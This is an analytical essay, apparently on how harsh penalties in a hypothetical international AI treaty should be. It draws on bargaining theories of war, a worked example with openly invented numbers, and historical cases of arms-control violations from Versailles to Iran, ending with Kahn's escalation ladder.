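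This works only if the danger is real, and the danger accumulates over repeated confrontations. If each one carried a 0.7 per cent risk of war before one side gave way, twenty would carry a 13 per cent risk. Leaders also have to guess the risk, and AI may make their guesses worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. They add that the superpowers spent decades developing procedures to manage the risk of nuclear war and have no equivalent for very advanced AI. If Washington thought the risk was 0.7 per cent when it was actually 7 per cent, it would be accepting an expected loss of 70 to avoid a loss of 10.

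### When submitting costs more than fighting

Wars are puzzling because both sides lose lives and money, when they could have agreed to the eventual settlement without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from finding such a bargain.

Imagine that the United States and China dispute something worth 100 to each of them. The United States would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war, and the war would do damage worth 10 to each side. Fighting is worth 70 to the United States (80 − 10) and 10 to China (20 − 10), so any division that gives the United States between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than war. More generally, suppose one side's chance of winning is q, and war does damage a to that side and b to the other, as fractions of the stakes. Both prefer peace whenever the first side's share lies between q − a and q + b. Such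 a share exists as long as war does some damage.

A penalty is a demand for a particular settlement. China's leaders do better by submitting if the penalty would leave China with 15, but by fighting if it would leave China with 5, even though they would probably lose. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed the break-even minimum, and to avoid war it must harm the accused less than fighting would. At a 20 per cent chance of detection, the minimum is four times the gain from cheating, so if the cheat's losses from war would be only three times the gain, no penalty can meet both conditions. The maximum penalty that avoids war may also be lower than national losses suggest, because a ruler who expects submission to topple him has less to lose from war than his country does.

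Fearon's answer to the puzzle is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, along with reasons to misrepresent it, and that they sometimes can't commit to keeping a bargain that both would prefer to war.

Private information matters because Washington doesn't know the harshest penalty that China's leaders would accept without going to war. Suppose it sees a 70 per cent chance that they would accept a penalty of up to 50, and a 30 per cent chance that they would accept only up to 20. A penalty of 20 is then safe, while one of 50 carries a 30 per cent chance of war. Asking them wouldn't help, since leaders who would accept 50 have a reason to claim that they would fight over 21. Game theorists call this the risk-return trade-off, a standard topic in courses on war, as in the lecture notes *The Causes of War*. It is also the most direct reason why a harsher penalty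 makes war more likely, since it may exceed what a government would accept when a lighter one would not.

AI makes these estimates harder to make. As Rendall and colleagues point out, analysts can count planes and missiles but not AI, and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. Both sides could then expect to do well in a war. If the United States puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and China puts its own at 45 per cent, the United States will demand at least 70 and China at least 35. Those demands total 105, which is more than the 100 available to divide.

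### Penalties that change who is stronger

Commitment problems can cause a war even when neither side has misjudged the other. Suppose this time that the United States is cheating. The stakes are again worth 100, with 10 coming this year and 90 over all later years. Whoever wins a war takes everything that remains, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The two countries are evenly matched today, but in a year the United States will have ASI, and China's chance of winning a war will fall from 50 per cent to 5 per cent.

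If China fights now, it can expect 40 (half of 100, less its losses from the war). If it waits, it can get at most the 10 available this year plus whatever an American government with ASI would concede. That government could expect 75.5 from a war over the remaining 90, so it would concede no more than 14.5. China can therefore get at most 24.5 by waiting, so it fights. Both countries would have done better by sharing everything equally, which gives each of them 50. The American government could promise an equal split, but next year it would have both the power and a reason to break that promise.

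The promise is worthless because the shift is so large and fast. If China's chance of winning fell only to 45 per cent, the United States would still concede up to about 50 of the later 90, which would be enough for China to wait. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Robert Powell's 2006 work as the standard demonstration that shifting power can turn bargaining into war even when both sides have complete information.

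A penalty can itself cause such a shift. China could pay a $200 billion fine and be roughly as strong the next year. If it instead lost $200 billion through the destruction of its AI chips, while the United States kept its own, it would fall further behind every year. It would have only an American promise not to use the advantage to demand more, and Chinese leaders might decide to fight while they still could. The risk of war therefore depends on what a penalty takes away as well as on how much it costs, and penalties that disarm the accused are probably the most dangerous for their size.

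The risk of war also depends on how well rivals can see each other's military investments. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investments rather than unplanned economic growth. In their model, peace prevails if rivals can see an investment perfectly, because a state that knows they would attack doesn't start. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may try to finish it in secret, so its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro present the model as an explanation of the Iraq War, which began in 2003 when the United States invaded over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

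An AI treaty would be closer to the hidden case than the visible one, because inspectors might take years to get good at finding secret data centres. Better inspection would deter cheating and give states less reason to attack a rival on suspicion.

### Punishing the innocent

A false accusation nearly brought American and Chinese forces into a confrontation in 2026. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts how an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to prepare an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but officials cancelled the operation after they found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The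 story comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

If the planned response had been a private question to Beijing, the same mistake would have caused some embarrassment. The danger came from pairing weak evidence with a forceful response. Officials also had time to check the evidence, which they might not have had under a treaty that called for immediate force.

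A more severe penalty does more harm if it is wrongly imposed, and that harm is harder to undo. A government can lift trade restrictions and pay compensation, but it can do little for people it has killed in a bombing.

An innocent state also has no good way to comply. A guilty government can end a confrontation by handing over its hidden chips, but an innocent one has none to hand over, so its denials look like defiance and the accusers may increase the pressure. Inspectors could sometimes disprove the accusation by visiting the suspected building, but they couldn't easily show that the state had no chips hidden elsewhere. If the penalty is severe, a state that never cheated might have to choose between ruin and war.

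More AI may mean more false alarms. Rendall and colleagues worry that AI will allow large-scale deception, including by third parties, so a country that wanted the two superpowers to fight could fake the evidence. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, lists four ways deterrence could fail, one of which is that states can no longer be confident who was behind an act. Its main concern here is aggressors who expect to escape blame, but investigators who can't tell who was responsible may also blame the wrong state.

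### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula combines these dangers. Its numbers are all invented, so it can show how the choice of penalty depends on the assumptions, but not which penalty a real treaty should use.

Let c be the chance that a state cheats during some period, and p the chance that the other parties catch it in time. Cheating that they miss does harm D. When they catch a cheat they impose the penalty, and with probability w this leads to a war that does harm W. There is also a chance f that they accuse the state falsely, which carries the same risk of war. The expected loss to the world is

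c[(1 − p)D + p·w·W] + f·w·W

A harsher penalty lowers the chance of cheating but raises the chance that enforcement leads to war. In this example, p is 0.6, D is 100, W is 500 and f is 0.02.

| Penalty | Chance of cheating (c) | Chance that enforcement leads to war (w) | Loss from missed cheating | Loss from war with a cheat | Loss from war with an innocent state | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
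| Light | 0.40 | 0.001 | 16.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 16.1 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Heavy | 0.05 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 9.5 |

The medium penalty is best. A heavy penalty halves the loss due to missed cheating, from 4 to 2, but raises the loss due to war from 0.8 to 7.5, because the overall chance of war rises from 0.16 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

A harsher penalty deters more cheating, so a larger share of the penalties falls on innocent states. Under the light penalty, the parties correctly accuse a cheat with probability 0.24 and falsely accuse a state with probability 0.02, so about one accusation in thirteen is false. Under the heavy penalty, the probability of a correct accusation falls to 0.03 while that of a false one stays at 0.02, so two in five accusations are false. The parties to a treaty with harsh penalties therefore need stronger evidence before they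 punish anyone.

Now suppose that undetected cheating would be ten times worse, so that D is 1,000, while the inspectors and the risk of war stay the same. The expected losses become about 160 for the light penalty, 41 for the medium and 27.5 for the heavy, so the heavy penalty is best. With these numbers, the heavy penalty becomes better than the medium one once D passes about 335, or two thirds of the harm from war.

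Many disagreements about how severe the penalty should be are probably disagreements about D. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky 2026) lists estimates that people in the AI industry were giving in September 2026 of the chance that AI destroys humanity. Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, put it at 10 per cent or more, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20, Elon Musk at 20 and Dario Amodei at 10 to 25. If human extinction counts as a loss of 10,000, on the scale where war is 500, and a cheat who escapes detection builds ASI, then someone who thinks ASI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone has a D of 1,000 and should prefer the heavy penalty. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 per cent has a D of 100 and should prefer the medium one. The two could agree about everything else, including how good the inspectors are and how Beijing would react.

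Evidence may not settle the matter soon. Gunitsky argues that such percentages express personal confidence rather than odds, because there are no past cases to calculate odds from. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by assumption, people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, isn't necessarily improbable. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't estimate how probable the threat is.

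Governments would also count harms other than extinction, such as domination by a rival, and they disagree about those too. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks, would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state that built it would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. A reader persuaded by this should choose a lower D and a milder penalty.

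Even with D at 1,000, the case for the heavy penalty is fragile. It assumes that the heavy penalty deters twice as well as the medium one. If governments don't believe the threat and cheat just as often as under the medium penalty, the heavy penalty's expected loss rises from 27.5 to 52, which is worse than the medium penalty's 41. More false alarms would also weaken the case: if f rose from 2 per cent to 10, the expected losses would be almost equal, at about 40 for the heavy penalty and 42 for the medium one.

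Better detection is a more useful change. If inspectors caught 90 per cent of cheats instead of 60, and nothing else changed, the expected loss with D at 1,000 would be about 11 for the medium penalty and 15 for the heavy one. People who disagree tenfold about the danger of ASI could then support the same penalty, which they can't do when inspection is poor. Spending on inspection may therefore settle more disputes about how severe the penalty should be than further argument about extinction would.

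The least certain number is w, the chance that enforcement leads to war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war with each other, but that doesn't show that w is small. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that the two countries avoided one by managing a danger that stayed high, and that they sometimes barely succeeded. Their success depended on direct communication, hours in which to decide, and an understanding of which acts would bring a nuclear response. The paper's model of how small wars draw in great powers multiplies the chance that a clash escalates by the chance that attempts to calm it fail, and it also fits a treaty dispute. If better communication halved w for the heavy penalty, its expected loss with D at 100 would fall from 9.5 to about 5.8, close to the medium penalty's 4.8.

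### Would states start a preventive war over AI?

The worked example assumes that the accused state starts the war, or at least chooses to fight back. The accuser might instead start a preventive war, to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, cites a precedent from the early 1960s, when American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. They did not do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

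Researchers disagree widely about whether anyone would go to war over AI. Patell and Guest put *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end of the estimates and work by the RAND researcher Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, by Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. If that is right, treaty members have to catch a cheating state before it builds AGI, because afterwards it may attack anyone who tries to catch up.

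*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a more alarming conclusion from Fearon's theory. It applies both of his causes of war to ASI and finds a significant risk that war breaks out before one state can finish building it. The essay puts most weight on the commitment problem, since a state with ASI could hardly make a credible promise not to use it.

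Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and strikes on its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over what looks like harmless activity. But they also think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and the two powers already dispute its status.

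The disagreement is partly about what leaders would believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to follow American AI development closely, partly through espionage, and to form a fairly accurate view of what it means for China. But the paper also notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND research, raised the problem that leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may also see more reason to attack. In the worked example, too, a leader who comes to believe D is higher should accept a greater risk of war. The warnings that persuade governments to sign a treaty could therefore also persuade them to enforce it too harshly.

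The sceptics seem to have the better argument for the world as it was in late 2026, when no treaty existed and governments disagreed about whether ASI was possible. Their case would be weaker under a treaty. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that AI progress offers no obvious threshold at which to attack, but a treaty would set one. Under the MIRI draft, a large unauthorised training run would also be presumed to aim at superintelligence, so it would no longer look harmless. A treaty could still make preventive war less likely overall, because inspectors would help each side see what the other was building. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, the danger arises when a treaty sets a clear limit but its inspectors are too weak to show that a suspected state has kept to it.

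## What happened when states were caught breaking arms-control agreements?

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, published "After Detection—What?" Negotiators were then arguing about whether instruments could detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after a test was detected. A government that expects inspectors to catch it may still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". In the break-even formula, C (the expected harm from the penalty) can therefore be close to zero even when detection is almost certain.

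Iklé's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) sorted the possible reactions into four: an outcry from world opinion, a political response from the injured country, military measures that restore the earlier balance, and measures that go further. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget. Restoring the balance wouldn't deter much either, because a cheat keeps its gain if nobody notices and loses only that gain if somebody does. Iklé called this "heads you lose, tails we're even". If p is the chance of detection and G is the gain, cheating is worth (1 − p)G on average, which is above zero unless detection is certain.

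So the injured country has to do more than catch up. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, explains why Iklé was pessimistic about whether a democracy would. Its voters would have to accept higher military spending and a more dangerous arms race, and its leaders might prefer to protect other policies that seemed more promising than punishing a past violation.

The table sets out what happened in the main cases since.

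| Case | How long it took | Main penalty | Return to compliance? | Force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | About 15 years of violations before Hitler renounced the limits in 1935 | Protests and threats of occupation | No | Not to enforce the limits |
| Soviet biological weapons | 12 years from American accusation to Russian admission | None | Doubtful | No |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 6 years from discovery to Soviet promise to destroy it | No new strategic arms treaty | Yes | No |
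| Russia's 9M729 missile | 5 years from public accusation to the treaty's end | Sanctions on two companies, then American withdrawal | No | No |
| Iraq | 12 years from ceasefire terms to invasion | Embargo, bombing, invasion | Largely, but unproven | Yes |
| North Korea | 13 years from first crisis to first nuclear test | Lost aid, UN sanctions | Partly, for 8 years | No |
| Iran | 24 years since exposure, unresolved | Sanctions, sabotage, strikes, war | Yes, from 2016 to 2019 | Yes |

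### Germany, Italy and Japan between the wars

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) limited Germany to a small army and banned it from having tanks, submarines or an air force. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) recounts how the German army evaded these limits throughout the 1920s, while the German government conceded as little as possible whenever the Allies caught a violation. Threats to occupy German territory worked best in the short term, but may have deepened German resentment of the treaty. By 1927 Britain and France were tired of enforcing it. They protested when Hitler renounced the limits in March 1935, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent as large as Britain's, far above what Versailles allowed.

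The victors of the First World War signed the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922, and for over a decade it stopped a race to build battleships. It had no inspectors, and some navies cheated on the weight of their ships. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* needed repairs at Gibraltar, where the British found that she was well over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers but imposed no penalty.

Japan left the naval treaty openly, giving notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, which argues against signing any AI treaty, cites this as a warning because the other navies had planned for years around limits that Japan no longer observed. The warning is only partly fair, because Japan gave the notice that the treaty required and the United States had not built all the ships it was allowed. Once Congress provided the money,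 American shipyards far outbuilt Japan's. But the largest expansion began only in 1940, and most of those ships weren't ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, so the buildup came too late to prevent the war.

### The Soviet Union and Russia

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak publicly in 1980, and the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. The convention allowed members to complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

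The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, partly because they didn't want to damage a government that was ending the Cold War. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. He agreed to mutual visits, but these broke down within a few years. The United States still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

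The compliant countries had warning of the violation from Sverdlovsk, although R Street Institute writes that they never saw it coming. But they lacked proof and a usable response. Roberts points out that the United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969 because it saw little value in them, so it was not going to rebuild them in retaliation. American credibility had also suffered in the 1980s, when Washington accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, known as "yellow rain", in Asia and failed to persuade many friendly governments.

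The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar ended better. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles. It required new early-warning radars to be on a country's borders and face outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide a national missile defence. In 1983 the United States found that the Soviet Union was building a huge radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and not facing outward. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space.

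The Reagan and Bush administrations insisted on demolition of the radar and said they would sign no new strategic arms treaty until the violation ended. In September 1989, six years after the discovery, Gorbachev agreed to destroy it. His foreign minister admitted the next month that the radar had been a clear violation.

Several things helped Washington prevail. Anyone with a satellite could photograph the radar, and because it was unfinished, it gave Moscow little benefit during the dispute. Moscow also wanted the new treaty that Washington was withholding. Koch and colleagues add that only two countries belonged to the ABM Treaty. America's allies doubted that the violation was serious, and would probably have weakened the demand if they had been members. But even Gorbachev took four years to give way, and a more conventional Soviet leader might never have done so. Roberts finds few cases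 of a violator returning to compliance without a change of regime.

A similar dispute, over Russia's 9M729 missile, ended without such a change. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under close inspection, but the inspections ended in 2001. Russia later tested a cruise missile that the United States concluded could fly within the banned range. American officials raised the missile privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014. Russia first denied that any such missile existed, then acknowledged the 9M729 but said its range was below 500 kilometres.

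The Obama administration considered economic and military responses but took no public action. The Trump administration put trade restrictions on two Russian companies in December 2017 and left the treaty in August 2019, also complaining that China had never been bound by it. Russia kept the missile and was freed from the treaty. The United States regained the right to build such missiles, but Iklé thought this kind of restoration would deter nobody.

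### Iraq and North Korea

After driving Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the United States and its allies had much more freedom to punish violations. The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors had the right to go anywhere at any time, and an economic embargo would stay in force until they were satisfied. Iraq filed false declarations and blocked visits. In 1991 it also destroyed most of its hidden weapons without letting inspectors watch, so it could never prove what it had destroyed. A defector's revelations in 1995 forced it to admit to much more than it had declared.

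In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. Koch and colleagues judge the operation counterproductive. Without inspectors, foreign intelligence services had to guess what Iraq still had, and they wrongly concluded that it had kept large stocks of weapons. The 2003 invasion was the harshest penalty in the modern record, but the invaders found almost no stocks, because Iraq had already given up most of what it was accused of hiding. Investigators later concluded that Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart his programmes once sanctions ended, mainly because he feared Iran, and he may have wanted Iran to believe that he still had the weapons.

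North Korea broke the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise not to build nuclear weapons, but was not attacked. It had joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it declared. The agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. The United States considered bombing its reactor complex, but North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul in return.

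The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suitable for making bombs. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, thought sanctions had played an important part in its decision. The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors that could have produced far more plutonium. But it also began a secret effort to enrich uranium, the other route to a bomb. When the United States confronted it about this in 2002, the deal collapsed. North Korea left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The UN then imposed sanctions, but North Korea has kept building weapons.

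Koch and colleagues put most weight on how much each side cared. Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong Il thought their survival was at stake, while many of the governments responsible for enforcement wanted to return to normal business. In a dispute over ASI, both sides might care a great deal, which would make the accusers less likely to lose interest but also make the accused less likely to give way.

### Iran from exposure to war

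In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret plant at Natanz for enriching uranium. Enrichment raises the concentration of the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, typically to below 5 per cent for power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. The IAEA's board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran at the end of 2006, four years after the plant's discovery.

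Sabotage came next. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while showing operators normal readings. It probably wrecked about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never admitted responsibility. Iran replaced the machines within months and kept enriching uranium. It didn't go to war, perhaps because the attack killed nobody and nobody claimed it.

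In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, limit its stockpile of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms and remove about two thirds of its centrifuges. In exchange, the other parties lifted many sanctions. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

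The deal set deadlines for disputes over access to undeclared sites. Iran had 14 days to satisfy the inspectors' concerns. If it failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to comply. Decisions needed only five votes, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block a visit. Under the MIRI draft, either founder could block one alone.

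A complaint of a serious breach went to the same commission for 15 days, to foreign ministers or an advisory panel for another 15, and back to the commission for five. The complaining state could then notify the Security Council. Under a rule known as snapback, the suspended UN sanctions would return automatically 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a veto, which usually blocks sanctions, would bring them back. The whole process took up to 65 days.

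The 2015 Iran nuclear deal set out a detailed penalty for Iranian cheating but did almost nothing to assure Iran that compliance would be rewarded. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors were reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Iran kept to them for about another year, then began to exceed them in steps, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. When the United States tried in 2020 to use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, most of the Security Council replied that it had given up that right by leaving.

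By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. On 12 June the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the visit never took place. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

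Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback against Iran on 28 August 2025, and the UN sanctions returned a month later, three weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. Legally, it worked as its drafters had intended. But Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and inspectors still could not enter the bombed sites. Iran had agreed with the IAEA in early September on terms for resuming inspections, but abandoned them after the sanctions returned.

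The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Preventing an Iranian bomb was a key reason President Trump gave for the war, according to Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran's nuclear program* (2026). The United States and Iran reached an interim agreement in June. It required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). The details of the nuclear dispute were left to sixty days of talks.

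Those talks hardly began. The two sides fell out over shipping lanes through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil, according to Xinhua's *As 60-day deadline for peace deal expires, U.S., Iran further apart* (2026). American aircraft bombed Iran for more than ten days in a row, Iran struck American bases in Jordan, Kuwait and Bahrain, and the United States resumed a naval blockade. The deadline passed on 17 August without a settlement. Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported that further mediation ended without a breakthrough at the start of November. The conflict was still unresolved in early December.

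The strikes destroyed most of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium, which sanctions had not done, but they also left inspectors knowing much less. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Iran had allowed no visits to the bombed sites since June 2025 and had not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at an undamaged power station. The IAEA did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

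Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling. In *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA answers that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect. Iran is legally obliged to admit the inspectors, but a government that expects more bombing has a strong reason not to show anyone where its uranium is. Iraq reacted in much the same way after 1998. Force reduced what each state could do, or might do, but also made what it did next harder to detect.

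An attack on data centres could have the same effect, because the accused state would probably expel the inspectors who had been looking for hidden chips. Copies of a trained model would be even easier to hide than a few hundred kilograms of uranium.

### What the record leaves out

The cases in the table are a biased sample because they leave out governments that were deterred from cheating. If 100 governments consider cheating on a treaty and fear of the penalty deters 95 of them, a historian who studies only the five violations will find that deterrence failed every time. Koch and colleagues admit that their four cases all involve violations, but reply that few arms-control agreements of the past century escaped violation. Even so, a treaty that was violated once may have prevented several other violations.

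The record is also biased in the other direction. Nobody can count the violations that stayed secret, and without a few defectors the Soviet biological programme might look much smaller today. Governments also avoid banning what they can't check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, while the United States wanted seven. They settled on a treaty that left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Its good record of compliance is therefore weak evidence of how they would have behaved under a treaty that was harder to verify.

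The record of enforcement is weakest against nuclear-armed states, where an AI treaty would need it most. Iraq and Iran, the two states that were attacked over their violations, had no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union and Russia had thousands, and for the three violations above they faced nothing harsher than a delayed treaty, restrictions on two companies and the end of an agreement that Russia was already breaking. Only one of those three disputes ended in clear compliance. Nobody has tried to enforce an arms-control treaty by bombing a nuclear-armed state, so there is no precedent to show whether it would work.

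### Do treaties bind only the honest?

Sceptics conclude that arms control restrains the countries that least need restraining. Koch and colleagues quote the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that the rivalry that makes states want an arms-control treaty also makes them unable to keep one. Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) traces a century of agreements in which, on her account, America's rivals did not share its idealism.

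In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) apply the argument to China, which they say "intends to cheat". They reason that American courts and companies would obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese ones did not, and that China would benefit from slowing the United States down while catching up. As evidence, they cite China's record on trade agreements and the German and Soviet precedents. They recommend that the United States deny China advanced chips and move as fast as possible.

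Germany is a poor precedent because the Allies imposed Versailles on it and it never accepted the treaty. Koch and colleagues found that governments are more likely to break agreements they were forced to sign. The Soviet precedent is more worrying, because the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention freely and cheated from the start. China has accepted few treaties that cap its own major forces, so there is little direct evidence of how it would behave under one. Dodge and Hochberg's claim about China's intentions is a prediction, but it is a reasonable assumption for anyone designing penalties, since a treaty that works only if China is honest would be of little use. The same is true of a treaty that relies on the United States keeping its word, since it abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal while Iran was complying.

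The export controls they prefer to a treaty are also hard to enforce. They concede that nobody rigorously polices the smuggling and cloud rentals that already give Chinese users access to restricted chips. If export controls leak that badly, Washington would have to look for hidden compute even without a treaty.

The case for arms control rests on delay and partial restraint more than on perfect compliance. The naval treaty held back battleship building for over a decade. The INF Treaty destroyed a whole class of missiles, and some thirty years passed before Russia deployed a banned one in numbers. The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium production for eight years, which was a real gain even though North Korea eventually got the bomb. The 2015 deal kept Iran about a year from a bomb's worth of uranium until after the United States left. Roberts, who is otherwise pessimistic about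 violators, also credits treaties with persuading many states that could have built forbidden weapons to comply, though some of them would have held back anyway.

Supporters of an AI treaty could value delay in the same way, because it would give researchers more time to learn to control more capable systems. But they would need much faster responses than the historical ones. Six years was soon enough to stop a half-built radar. In the 65 days that the Iran deal allowed for restoring sanctions, the 5,000 chips in western China, running at half speed, could do fourteen times the computation that the MIRI draft permits for a single training run. Daley argues that catching a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model tells the other parties about the breach too late for them to stop it. He proposes that they monitor runs in progress and agree beforehand on what counts as a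 serious breach and what will follow.

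## What steps should lie between suspicion and force?

A government that suspects cheating could begin with a private question and end by bombing a building. The steps in between determine how much computing a cheating government finishes during the dispute and how many chances both governments get to stop before a war. Strategists usually picture these steps as an escalation ladder, with each rung more severe than the last.

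### Kahn's ladder and its critics

The best-known escalation ladder comes from Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. His *On Escalation* (1965) set out 44 rungs in seven groups, from diplomatic gestures to nuclear war against civilians. Six thresholds separate the groups, and each marks a sharp change in the kind of conflict. One is the first use of nuclear weapons. A higher one, which Kahn called "central sanctuary", is an attack on a superpower's homeland.

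Thresholds help to limit a conflict because two enemies can recognise them without negotiating. Kahn argued, in extracts collected by the Hudson Institute, the think tank he co-founded, that no line in war was as clear as the one between using nuclear weapons and not using them, and that governments can seldom restore such a line once someone has crossed it. An AI treaty would have its own thresholds. Once one party had sabotaged another's data centre, both would probably find further sabotage easier to order.

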